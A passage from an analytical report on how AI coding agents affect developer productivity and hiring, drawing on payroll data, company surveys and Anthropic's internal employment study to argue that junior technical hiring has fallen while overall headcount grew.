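These effects are far larger than those Chen and Stratton found, partly because they are for people who used the tools. Demirer and colleagues also averaged each developer's percentage gain, which gives occasional contributors the same weight as full-time professionals. When developers adopted agents that worked alongside them, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter.

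Some of the effect may come from people trying new tools when they are about to be busy. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging programs, and found a lasting 23 percent rise in commits. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so they treat 23 percent as the upper limit on this bias. That is small next to AI's effect on commits, but if a bias of similar size affected releases, it would account for most of the 30 percent increase.

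Release counts also don't measure how much each release contains, which can range from one small correction to a year's work. If developers put more into each release, the count would not reflect the increase.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software as a series of stages. Each one combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing. If AI multiplies the earlier output by $A$ and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

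$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output. The elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is near zero, each input is useless without the other. Demirer and colleagues find that a $\sigma$ of 0.25 fits their data, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3.

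At a stage where $\theta$ is 0.5, output rises by 21 percent if AI doubles the amount of code, and by only 26 percent if AI produces ten times as much or even an unlimited amount. Computer scientists know a similar limit as Amdahl's law.

Adding people would raise output much more. With ten times as much code and twice as much human effort at this stage, output would be 2.5 times its original level. A company that wanted to make full use of its agents would therefore have a strong reason to hire reviewers, if there was enough demand for its software.

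This conclusion depends on people continuing to do the later stages. The estimate of 0.25 describes how code and review combined while people did most of the reviewing. If a company lets AI approve changes, as the company studied by He and colleagues began to do, AI does some of the work that counts as human effort in the model, and the limit on output rises without any new jobs.

Weak demand could be another obstacle. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of apps had hardly any users. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them.

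If customers have little use for more apps, faster development will not create many jobs making them. The result has limited relevance to AI companies, though, because app stores exclude software that organizations write for themselves. The GitHub data show a large increase in commits, but they cover only public projects and do not measure employment.

### From the tools of 2025 to the agents of late 2026

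AI companies now use agents that are considerably more capable than those in the trials, and even the company data end in March or April 2026. The slowdown in METR's first trial is therefore a poor guide to the effect of current tools. The trial's main lasting lesson is that developers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

The effect on coding has probably grown since these studies. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits was stable for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They credit better models more than practice. A study by He and colleagues found that developers' gains grew with accumulated use, and that the gap between AI users and non-users did not widen after new models came out. But hardly anyone at the company in the study was still working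 without AI by then, and the method could not detect an improvement that reached everyone at once. Better models and practice could both have contributed, and both imply larger gains in late 2026.

It is less certain whether more of the gain now reaches finished software. Better agents make fewer mistakes, which shortens reviews, and they can review one another's code, but they also produce more code to review. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security were slowing her team down, and that writing code rarely did anymore.

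Her team, like most of the companies in these studies, makes a product for customers. When researchers at an AI company merge new code, the next step is often an experiment, which needs compute and someone to interpret the results. None of these studies measured how much a gain in coding speed shortens the whole process, including the experiment.

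## Hiring of software developers since 2022

The number of American software developers reached a record in February 2026, and Chen and Stratton found no measurable fall in engineering jobs at companies that adopted agents. But companies could be hiring experienced developers while turning beginners away, and the total would hardly change because beginners are a small part of the workforce.

### Payroll records of young workers

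Three Stanford economists looked for such a change in records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million workers at American companies. In August 2025, the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised the figure to 16 percent that November, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) raised it to 19 percent, using data through June 2026.

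The gap grew more slowly than these figures suggest, because the method changed. The first two figures are adjusted for shocks to individual companies, while the third is unadjusted. The unadjusted gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent about a year later.

The latest version tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of companies. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

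The table gives differences in employment growth over this period, in percentage points. The first column of figures compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. The other two are based on records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. They show the difference associated with one standard deviation more automation, where AI does the task, or complementary use, where AI helps a person do it.

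| Age | Most exposed vs. least exposed | More automation | More complementary use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

In the first column, only the youngest group's figure is statistically significant. The automation figures are significant up to age 30. Coding agents mostly do tasks themselves, so the automation column is more relevant to them.

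The gap came from hiring, not from companies dismissing young people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Starting salaries for young people showed no clear relationship with exposure.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and other explanations

Several other changes at about the same time could have hurt young office workers. American interest rates started rising in March 2022. Technology companies' pandemic hiring boom was ending. A tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development at once, which made developers more expensive to employ. Remote work may also have made beginners harder to train.

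Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The estimates are for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed:

| Characteristic held constant | Difference in growth (points) | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
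| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, but the test behind this finding is weaker than it looks. Its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. The timing is better evidence that rates explain little, because the gap kept growing as rates stabilized and then fell.

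Over-hiring explains part of the decline since 2020. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded all computer occupations, and separately all technology companies, to test explanations specific to the technology industry, such as the tax change. The results hardly changed, so the tax change cannot explain why young people's employment also fell in customer service. It could still explain some of the decline among young developers, because excluding developers from the data cannot show why companies hired fewer of them.

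Of the three controls, education makes the biggest difference. Holding the share of college graduates constant cuts the estimate in half, and with all three controls it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This could be because something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without this control as the ends of a range.

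Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that remote work accounted for much more of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis with payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement probably comes from the different data sources.

Another possibility is that companies hired fewer people overall. Most people in their forties already have a job, whereas the whole 22-to-25 group turns over every four years and depends on new hiring. A general slowdown would therefore affect young people most even without AI. It might also affect occupations exposed to AI more than others, because more of them require a degree and people enter them later. But the gap also appears in occupations that do not require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though that sample is small.

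The size of the gap is also uncertain outside ADP's customers. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the confidence interval for the survey estimate includes zero. The two estimates are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. Those industries include software companies, so the discrepancy matters less for developers than for the economy as a whole.

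Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the divergence. There is good evidence that companies hired fewer entry-level developers, but weaker evidence about how much of that drop is due to AI.

### Anthropic's study of unemployment and job-finding

*Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), by the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, uses the government's monthly household survey instead of payroll data. It measures an occupation's exposure to AI by how people already use Claude at work, giving automated tasks full weight and assisted tasks half. By this measure, computer programmers are the most exposed occupation, with 75 percent of their tasks covered.

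Massenkoff and McCrory found no measurable rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers compared with workers who had no exposure. They estimate that they would have detected a rise of about one percentage point. But the monthly rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations averaged 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. They found no such fall for people over 25.

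Hiring can fall while unemployment stays steady. The survey lists no previous occupation for someone who has never had a job, so a graduate looking for her first programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer. She may also take another kind of job or go back to school. The survey can also misrecord job changes.

The agreement with the payroll study makes the hiring figures more credible, because the data are independent. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because both studies compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, and anything else that discouraged companies from hiring young office workers would affect both results.

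### Companies that hire less without laying people off

Asking employers avoids part of this problem, because they know why they left a job unfilled. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company eliminated the position (Neely, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, 2026). Most of the companies hiring less expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more, mainly to introduce the AI tools.

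Some of the lost work had been done by outside contractors rather than the companies' own employees. Nine companies cut back on outsourcing, including software development, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that offshore contractors were especially affected. An American company could therefore keep all its own developers while fewer people worldwide write its software.

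Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so two thirds is not an estimate for the whole economy. All are Anthropic customers and probably get more out of AI than most companies do. Managers may also credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Layoff counts miss nearly all of this, because they don't include jobs that were never advertised. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted 54,836 job cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, about 5 percent of the total. In February 2026 the share was about 10 percent. Some cuts target developers. The Australian software company WiseTech said that month it would cut about 2,000 jobs over two years as part of an AI "transformation", shrinking some teams, including development, by up to half, according to the Australian financial site Switzer.

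Companies have a reason to blame layoffs on AI, which sounds better to investors than weak sales. New York asks companies planning mass layoffs whether technology is a cause, and none of the 160 that had filed since March 2025 said yes, according to the technology blogger kcalhoon. The companies may have exaggerated AI's role to investors or played it down to the state.

### The recovery in job postings

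Demand for software developers has recovered somewhat. American job postings for developers rose by nearly 15 percent after Claude Code came out in February 2025, while postings for all jobs fell by 7 percent, according to figures from the job site Indeed that the Chinese financial site CFi reported in July 2026. Developer postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, which implies they were about 37 percent below it when the recovery began. Indeed economist Guillermo Gallacher thinks that greater exposure to AI, which had been associated with fewer postings, may be becoming associated with more.

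Beginners have gained little from the recovery in hiring. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that senior and AI-related jobs led the recovery, while employment of young developers fell by 20 percent. Senior jobs made up 71 percent of the growth in postings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to a machine-written DoNews brief on Indeed's data (2026).

The rise in job postings is weaker evidence of demand than a rise in employment would be, because employers don't fill every job they post. AI may also have made postings less reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers with AI tools post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

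Hiring in general also picked up in the second half of 2026. Job postings worldwide rose by 4.6 percent in the third quarter after falling in the second (Gibson, *AI, big data, cloud and cybersecurity boost job market*, 2026). American job openings reached 7.7 million in October, the most in more than two years (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years*, 2026). Neither figure is specific to developers, but the upturn could help show why young developers were hurt. If the main cause was a general slowdown, their employment should now start to recover, whereas if it was AI, companies should keep hiring mostly experienced people.

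### Why junior and senior demand can diverge

Suppose a software project takes 10 hours of planning and checking by a senior developer and 30 hours of coding by a junior one. A coding agent takes over 24 of the junior developer's hours but adds 2 hours of checking for the senior developer, so the project now takes 12 senior hours and 6 junior hours. If cheaper software leads the company to do twice as many projects, it needs 24 senior hours instead of 10 and 12 junior hours instead of 30.

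To keep its junior developers busy, the company would have to do five times as many projects, which would take six times as many senior hours as before. It might not find enough senior developers to work those hours, and such a shortage can limit the growth that junior jobs depend on.

This example assumes that AI takes over junior work first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it might, because AI learns most easily from written knowledge, which is also what new graduates mainly have to offer. Experienced workers have learned more on the job, such as which part of an old program breaks when somebody changes it. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on practical experience. But the result for formal knowledge disappears after controlling for education,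 so it adds little to the earlier evidence.

Training costs also give companies less reason to hire beginners. Colleagues spend time training a beginner, and her routine work used to offset some of the cost. If an agent does that work more cheaply, the company gets little in return for training her until she is experienced, and by then a competitor can hire her away.

### Where experienced developers come from

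Neely warns that a company that hires no juniors for five years will lack mid-level experts in ten. He cites a company in Anthropic's interviews that decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. He thinks junior analysts learn what to question by writing such queries and defending the results.

A cut in junior hiring is easy to overlook because it reduces the supply of senior developers only years later. Suppose an industry hires 1,000 beginners a year, and each takes ten years to become a senior developer. If it hires only 500 a year for five years, it will still gain 1,000 senior developers a year for the first decade, then 500 a year for the next five years. By the time companies notice the shortage, any extra beginners they hire will need another ten years to become senior. No single company has much reason to prevent this,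 since it would pay for the training and its competitors would share the benefit.

How serious the shortage becomes depends partly on whether beginners can learn in other ways. Huxiu reports that one law firm in the interviews now has junior and senior lawyers review AI's drafts together so that the juniors still develop judgment. Software companies could do the same with code review, though it takes up the time of senior developers, who are already the bottleneck. The shortage would also matter less if AI could do senior developers' work within ten years, but then those jobs would be at risk as well.

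### How far developers can stand in for AI researchers

None of these studies can separate out AI researchers. ADP's data do not identify employers, its main sample leaves out companies founded after January 2021, and a few thousand people at the leading AI companies would barely affect figures for millions of workers.

Developers are still a reasonable guide to which AI research jobs are most exposed, because much of the junior work is the same. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's technical hiring has also shifted away from junior positions. AI researchers are on average more senior than developers, so if experience continues to protect people, a smaller share of AI researchers than of developers is at risk. But AI companies adopt the best agents early, so their experienced staff may lose that protection sooner than developers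 elsewhere.

Hiring of software developers is a poor guide to the total number of AI research jobs. Most companies hire developers to make products or run the business, and cut back when sales are weak or borrowing is expensive. AI companies pay for much of their research with investors' money, and could triple their staff during a slump in ordinary software hiring. If they lost that funding, they could also lay off researchers whose work no AI agent can do, and the fall in headcount would be little evidence of automation's effect.

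## Staffing inside companies that build AI

Anthropic has handed most of its coding to AI, and over about the same period it has tripled its staff. It now has more than 3,500 employees, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Few of its technical hires are beginners anymore. Its revenue also rose very fast, so we can't tell from the growth in staff alone whether automation created or removed jobs.

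### How much of the work AI does

Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent. According to Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It started rising in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. One employee had gone about five months without writing any code.

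Other parts of the work are less automated. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's six groups of tasks. Use grew in every group between January and August 2026, notably for technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. Agents also succeeded more often over the year, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

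Agents do best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable ones. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute, or $22 an hour. People still chose the problem and how to score the answers. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

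Anthropic also tested research judgment by collecting 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asking several models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than researchers, because the test only included cases where the researcher could have done better. But the improvement over five months matters for jobs, because choosing the next step is a large part of what researchers still do themselves.

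In a March 2026 survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Employees in an earlier Anthropic survey had reported a 50 percent gain. The company thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, and METR's trials are a reason to distrust such estimates. If the fourfold estimate were right, Anthropic could have done its pre-AI amount of research with a quarter of the researchers.

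Some of the time saved went into work that nobody would otherwise have done, which made up 27 percent of Claude-assisted work in the earlier survey. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Because Anthropic had been putting this work off, automating it eliminated no jobs, and it created few new ones.

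### How many hours agents work

Both companies compare the hours that agents run with the hours that people work:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent hours per human hour, whole company | 6 | not given |
| Agent hours per human hour, research organization | 19 | 3.1 |
| Date | August 2026 | mid-August 2026 |

The figure of 19 comes from Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a detailed Korean summary of the study by Wilmers and colleagues. According to Park, the study counts only sessions that employees start themselves. When one agent hands work to several others, the study adds up all their hours. It leaves out waits longer than 30 minutes and assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week. The ratio is too high if shorter waits count as work, since some of the agent hours are then idle time, or if employees work more than 40 hours.

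OpenAI's figure covers most but not all of its researchers' agent use, and the company counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The difference between 19 and 3.1 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has automated more of its research.

Accounts of the Anthropic study also disagree about when agents first worked more hours than people. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives March 2026, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which retells a Guardian story, gives May. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains that the March date combines agents directed by employees with agents that run on their own. May could be when the employee-directed agents alone passed human hours. March is the better date for all agents together, but the sixfold figure for August covers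 only employee-directed agents, so the two aren't points in the same data series.

People would supply 5 percent of the labor in Anthropic's research organization if an agent hour were worth a human hour, and about 34 percent if it were worth a tenth as much. Either way, the human share of the effective workforce has fallen sharply, since human hours at OpenAI still exceeded agent hours until June 2026.

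Agents also cost money. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts exceed $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it may still be spending more on agents for each of its heaviest users than it would on several additional colleagues. The research budget can therefore grow a lot without paying for many more people.

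### Whom Anthropic hired

Wilmers and colleagues had much better data than outsiders do. They combined Anthropic's employment records with logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars, internal messages and interviewers' notes on thousands of hires, and they interviewed 17 employees.

The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in mid-2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. Some accounts of the study misreport the second change as a drop in headcount. According to passages quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), technical hiring kept growing in absolute terms, but hiring in sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, and the technical share of the company fell from 61 to 56 percent.

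These percentages imply roughly the following numbers, if Anthropic has 3,500 employees now and had a third as many before:

| | Before | Now | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All employees | 1,170 | 3,500 | 3.0-fold |
| Non-technical staff | 460 | 1,540 | 3.4-fold |
| Technical staff | 710 | 1,960 | 2.8-fold |
| Junior technical staff | 150 | 270 | 1.8-fold |
| Other technical staff | 560 | 1,690 | 3.0-fold |

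The dates of the percentages don't match exactly, so the table is approximate. But only large errors would reverse the main results. The technical workforce grew nearly as fast as the company, and even the number of junior technical employees probably rose.

The outlook for beginners applying now is worse than the staff numbers suggest. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27 percent to 9 percent, so the company would have to hire three times as many technical people to take on the same number of beginners. Park also reports that the junior share of technical job postings had fallen to 6 percent, with the steepest decline after December 2025.

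Employees' accounts fit this timing. In January 2026, teams that used Claude heavily began to discuss needing fewer juniors, because they could leave more of the routine coding and bug-hunting to Claude. One employee said its effect on the work of performance engineers, who make programs run faster, "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". On this kind of work, Claude went from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup. By April, engineering and research teams had made junior technical hiring a lower priority.

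Two comparisons within Anthropic make AI a more likely cause. In non-technical departments, the junior share hardly changed, at about 26 percent of hires and 25 percent of staff, whereas a general preference for experienced people would have affected the whole company. The number of junior employees also grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work, according to Wallstreetcn. However, Anthropic became much better known during this period, which may have made it easier to attract experienced engineers.

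In an April 2026 survey, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams reported cutting back on hiring because of AI, as did one in five managers of software teams. The effect on total hiring could still be small. If a third of managers each hired 20 percent fewer people than planned and the rest didn't change their plans, hiring would fall by about 7 percent. Any managers who hired more because of AI would make the drop smaller.

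Most managers also said they now look for different skills. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that they prefer senior engineers for their good judgment and ability to work without supervision, not for their specialist knowledge, which interviewers now mention less. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a similar reason in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. He says an experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments that Claude can now run, so "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

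Clark's argument resembles Fourie's model of a leader with judgment and a team that carries out the work. At Anthropic, the number of leaders seems to be growing as AI replaces part of the team. This growth can continue only while the company finds enough people with good intuition and enough worthwhile projects for them.

### Engineers who adopted agents and engineers who did not

Output per person rose in many jobs at Anthropic. The average engineer made about five times as many commits in mid-2026 as in December 2025, and salespeople closed more deals. But at a company growing this quickly, output might rise for reasons other than automation. For example, salespeople close more deals when more customers want the product.

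To isolate the effect of agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared the change in commits among 192 engineers who adopted them with the change over the same months among 74 who had not yet done so. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Chen and Stratton used a similar method to compare companies.

Commits rose quickly after adoption, and the increase was statistically significant. Wilmers and colleagues caution that "tool adoption is not random". An engineer may start using agents because she has just joined a project that needs a lot of code, and her commits would have risen anyway. The non-adopters may also have had unusual jobs, given how widely the company uses Claude.

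The study also checked whether the additional code was worse. It compared agents' code with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Developers deleted or reversed both kinds equally often within 90 days. The comparison is well designed, but it could miss a difference in quality if people give agents the easier changes and keep the difficult ones, because agents' code should then last longer than human code.

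The comparison, like the Copilot trials, cannot show how agents affected hiring, because both groups work for the same employer. More commits also don't necessarily mean more finished work, as Chen and Stratton found.

### Agents that wait for people

In the sessions that employees started, agents spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for someone to respond. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. If they are right, a company that wants more work from its agents has a reason to hire more people to direct them.

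Waiting time alone cannot establish this. Suppose an engineer runs five sessions, and each works for 10 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of her attention. Attending to all five takes her 50 minutes, so each session works for 10 minutes out of every 50 and waits for the other 40, or 80 percent of the time. A sixth session would not increase output, but a second engineer would double it. A session would also wait 80 percent of the time if it worked for 10 minutes while the engineer was in a meeting and she came back 40 minutes after it had finished. In that case she has attention to spare, and hiring a colleague wouldn't help.

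Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent uses little computing power while it waits, so leaving it idle wastes less than leaving idle a factory machine that the company has already bought. A company might reasonably let hundreds of agents sit idle to keep its researchers always busy.

Other evidence for the bottleneck is stronger. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything her agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute:

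| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---:|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9 percent of the agents' output. Much of it may not need reading, such as an agent's notes on steps that worked. But people must decide which parts to read, and agents give them little help with that. One engineer complained that agents treat every request as equally urgent, like children who ask for help with a juice box and a bleeding finger with the same urgency.

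Employees responded with what the study calls meta-work: writing instructions for agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and setting agents to check one another. The share of chats with Claude devoted to meta-work rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, according to an automatic classifier applied to one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. In the infrastructure group it was 29 percent. These figures are shares of chats, though some news stories reported the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, which also includes time away from Claude.

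Meta-work is a clear example of automation creating new tasks for people, but it is also an attempt to make those tasks unnecessary. One employee built an agent that sorts through other agents' requests, and others have agents review agents' work. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the number of guides employees had written for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500. An engineer who writes down how to handle a common problem may spare all her colleagues from having to solve it again. The need for human attention may therefore support hiring for a while and then fall, even without a new model.

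The median employee's time in meetings also rose by 20 percent in a year. Some of that comes from the company's growth and from hiring in jobs that involve many meetings, but the rise was still 16 percent among technical staff who do not manage anyone. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which they have to talk through. Because the company was also growing, the calendar data cannot separate this effect from the extra meetings that come with having more colleagues.

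### Work that disappears without a layoff

Anthropic reassigns people whose work AI takes over. In spring 2026, a design team that wrote short texts for the company's website, including greetings on the Claude app, built a system that let AI write them. The team then switched to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic also has an early warning system for jobs at risk.

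Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to AI agents, and one team stopped its sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Posts in one of the main channels for technical questions declined too. Neither change would appear in a count of employees, although AI had taken over work that people used to do for their colleagues.

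Coding is also spreading to people who are not engineers. Zhou reports that non-technical employees at Anthropic each used Claude for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month in May 2026. One salesperson spent three to four hours building a dashboard that would once have taken engineers several days. Some of these programs replace work that engineers would have done, and others would never have been a high enough priority for engineers to build.

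A fast-growing company can easily reassign employees because it has vacancies to fill. If Anthropic stopped growing, the same amount of automation could lead to layoffs. Reassignment also doesn't help people who don't work there yet. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of the company's measures "directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

### Objections to the study

On October 23, 2026, a week after the study came out, the Guardian published criticism of it from Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale. He questioned why Anthropic had released the study shortly before an expected sale of shares. He said it was "written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares" and that no outside auditor had checked it. Anthropic has since gone public and is worth about $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

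Posada's objection is serious for measures that Anthropic defined itself, such as agent hours. A company that sells agents benefits from reporting a high count, and small changes in the definition can change the count a lot. Outsiders cannot recalculate it because Anthropic published only totals and charts. The objection is weaker for staffing. Companies decide which new employees count as junior, but total headcount is hard to misstate for long, particularly for a public company.

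Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to give software work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. The criticism is of Anthropic's decision, not the data. Hochstein, like Neely, worries about where senior engineers will come from.

Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University, commenting on the wider job market and not on the study, has found that conditions in occupations exposed to AI were getting worse before ChatGPT came out. He suggested that companies may be reversing pandemic-era hiring or blaming AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. The first explanation cannot apply to a company that has just tripled in size. The second might, since managers at Anthropic have good reason to believe in the product they build.

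### What a growing headcount can show

Anthropic's growth rules out the prediction that a company will need fewer people as soon as AI writes most of its code. It doesn't show how automation affected the number of jobs, because nobody knows how many people the company would have hired without coding agents. Its staff tripled. If it would have grown fivefold without the agents, they left the company with 40 percent fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had. If it would only have doubled, they left it with 50 percent more.

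Wilmers and colleagues compare Anthropic with Google and Meta at about the same age. After adjusting for inflation, Anthropic's revenue per employee in the year to April 2026 was two to four times that of Google in 2003 and Meta in 2009. AI companies have to spend far more of their revenue on computing power than those two did, which leaves less to spend on staff, so their revenue per employee would be high even if AI had not saved any work.

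Some of the revenue growth that seems to obscure automation's effect on Anthropic's staffing is itself an effect of automation, so it can't simply be subtracted. Anthropic sells coding agents, so when they improve, they save its own engineers' time and bring in more revenue, which pays for more engineers. A company that only buys the agents saves labor without gaining that revenue, so better agents could lead it to cut its workforce even though they helped Anthropic's grow.

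Investment also makes it harder to judge how automation affects staffing, because it lets a company hire for work that has not yet earned anything. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August 2026, as the use of agents rose, but OpenAI notes that its compute supply had also grown a lot. If a lack of compute had been limiting experiments, researchers might have run almost as many without agents. OpenAI's report does not include the number of researchers it employs, so it cannot show whether the extra experiments came with extra jobs.

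Anthropic is hiring more engineers, and a much smaller share of them are beginners. The second change is better evidence about automation, because money from customers and investors can explain the extra hiring but does not obviously explain the shift away from beginners. The timing of that shift, the contrast with non-technical departments and the managers' own answers all suggest that AI is a cause.

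Growth so far is also a poor guide to what comes next. In Fourie's model, a team keeps growing until shortly before it shrinks. In a survey of 1,334 Anthropic employees that Zhou describes, more than half thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their work by 2030. A company that expects this can still have good reason to hire, because an engineer who helps it stay ahead of competitors for two years may be worth her salary even if it doesn't need her in the third.

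A period when money stops growing but agents keep improving would be a better test. If Anthropic kept adding technical staff then, it would be choosing to spend a limited budget on people rather than on compute and more agents. If it stopped replacing engineers who left, the past year's staff growth would look more like a result of rising revenue than of a lasting need for people.

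## Coordination costs, growing complexity and the pace of research

Coding agents can write code in minutes that used to take days, but someone still has to choose the experiment, wait for it to run and interpret the results. As coding gets faster, these steps take up a growing share of a project's time. They protect jobs only if adding people can speed them up and using agents cannot.

### Amdahl's law

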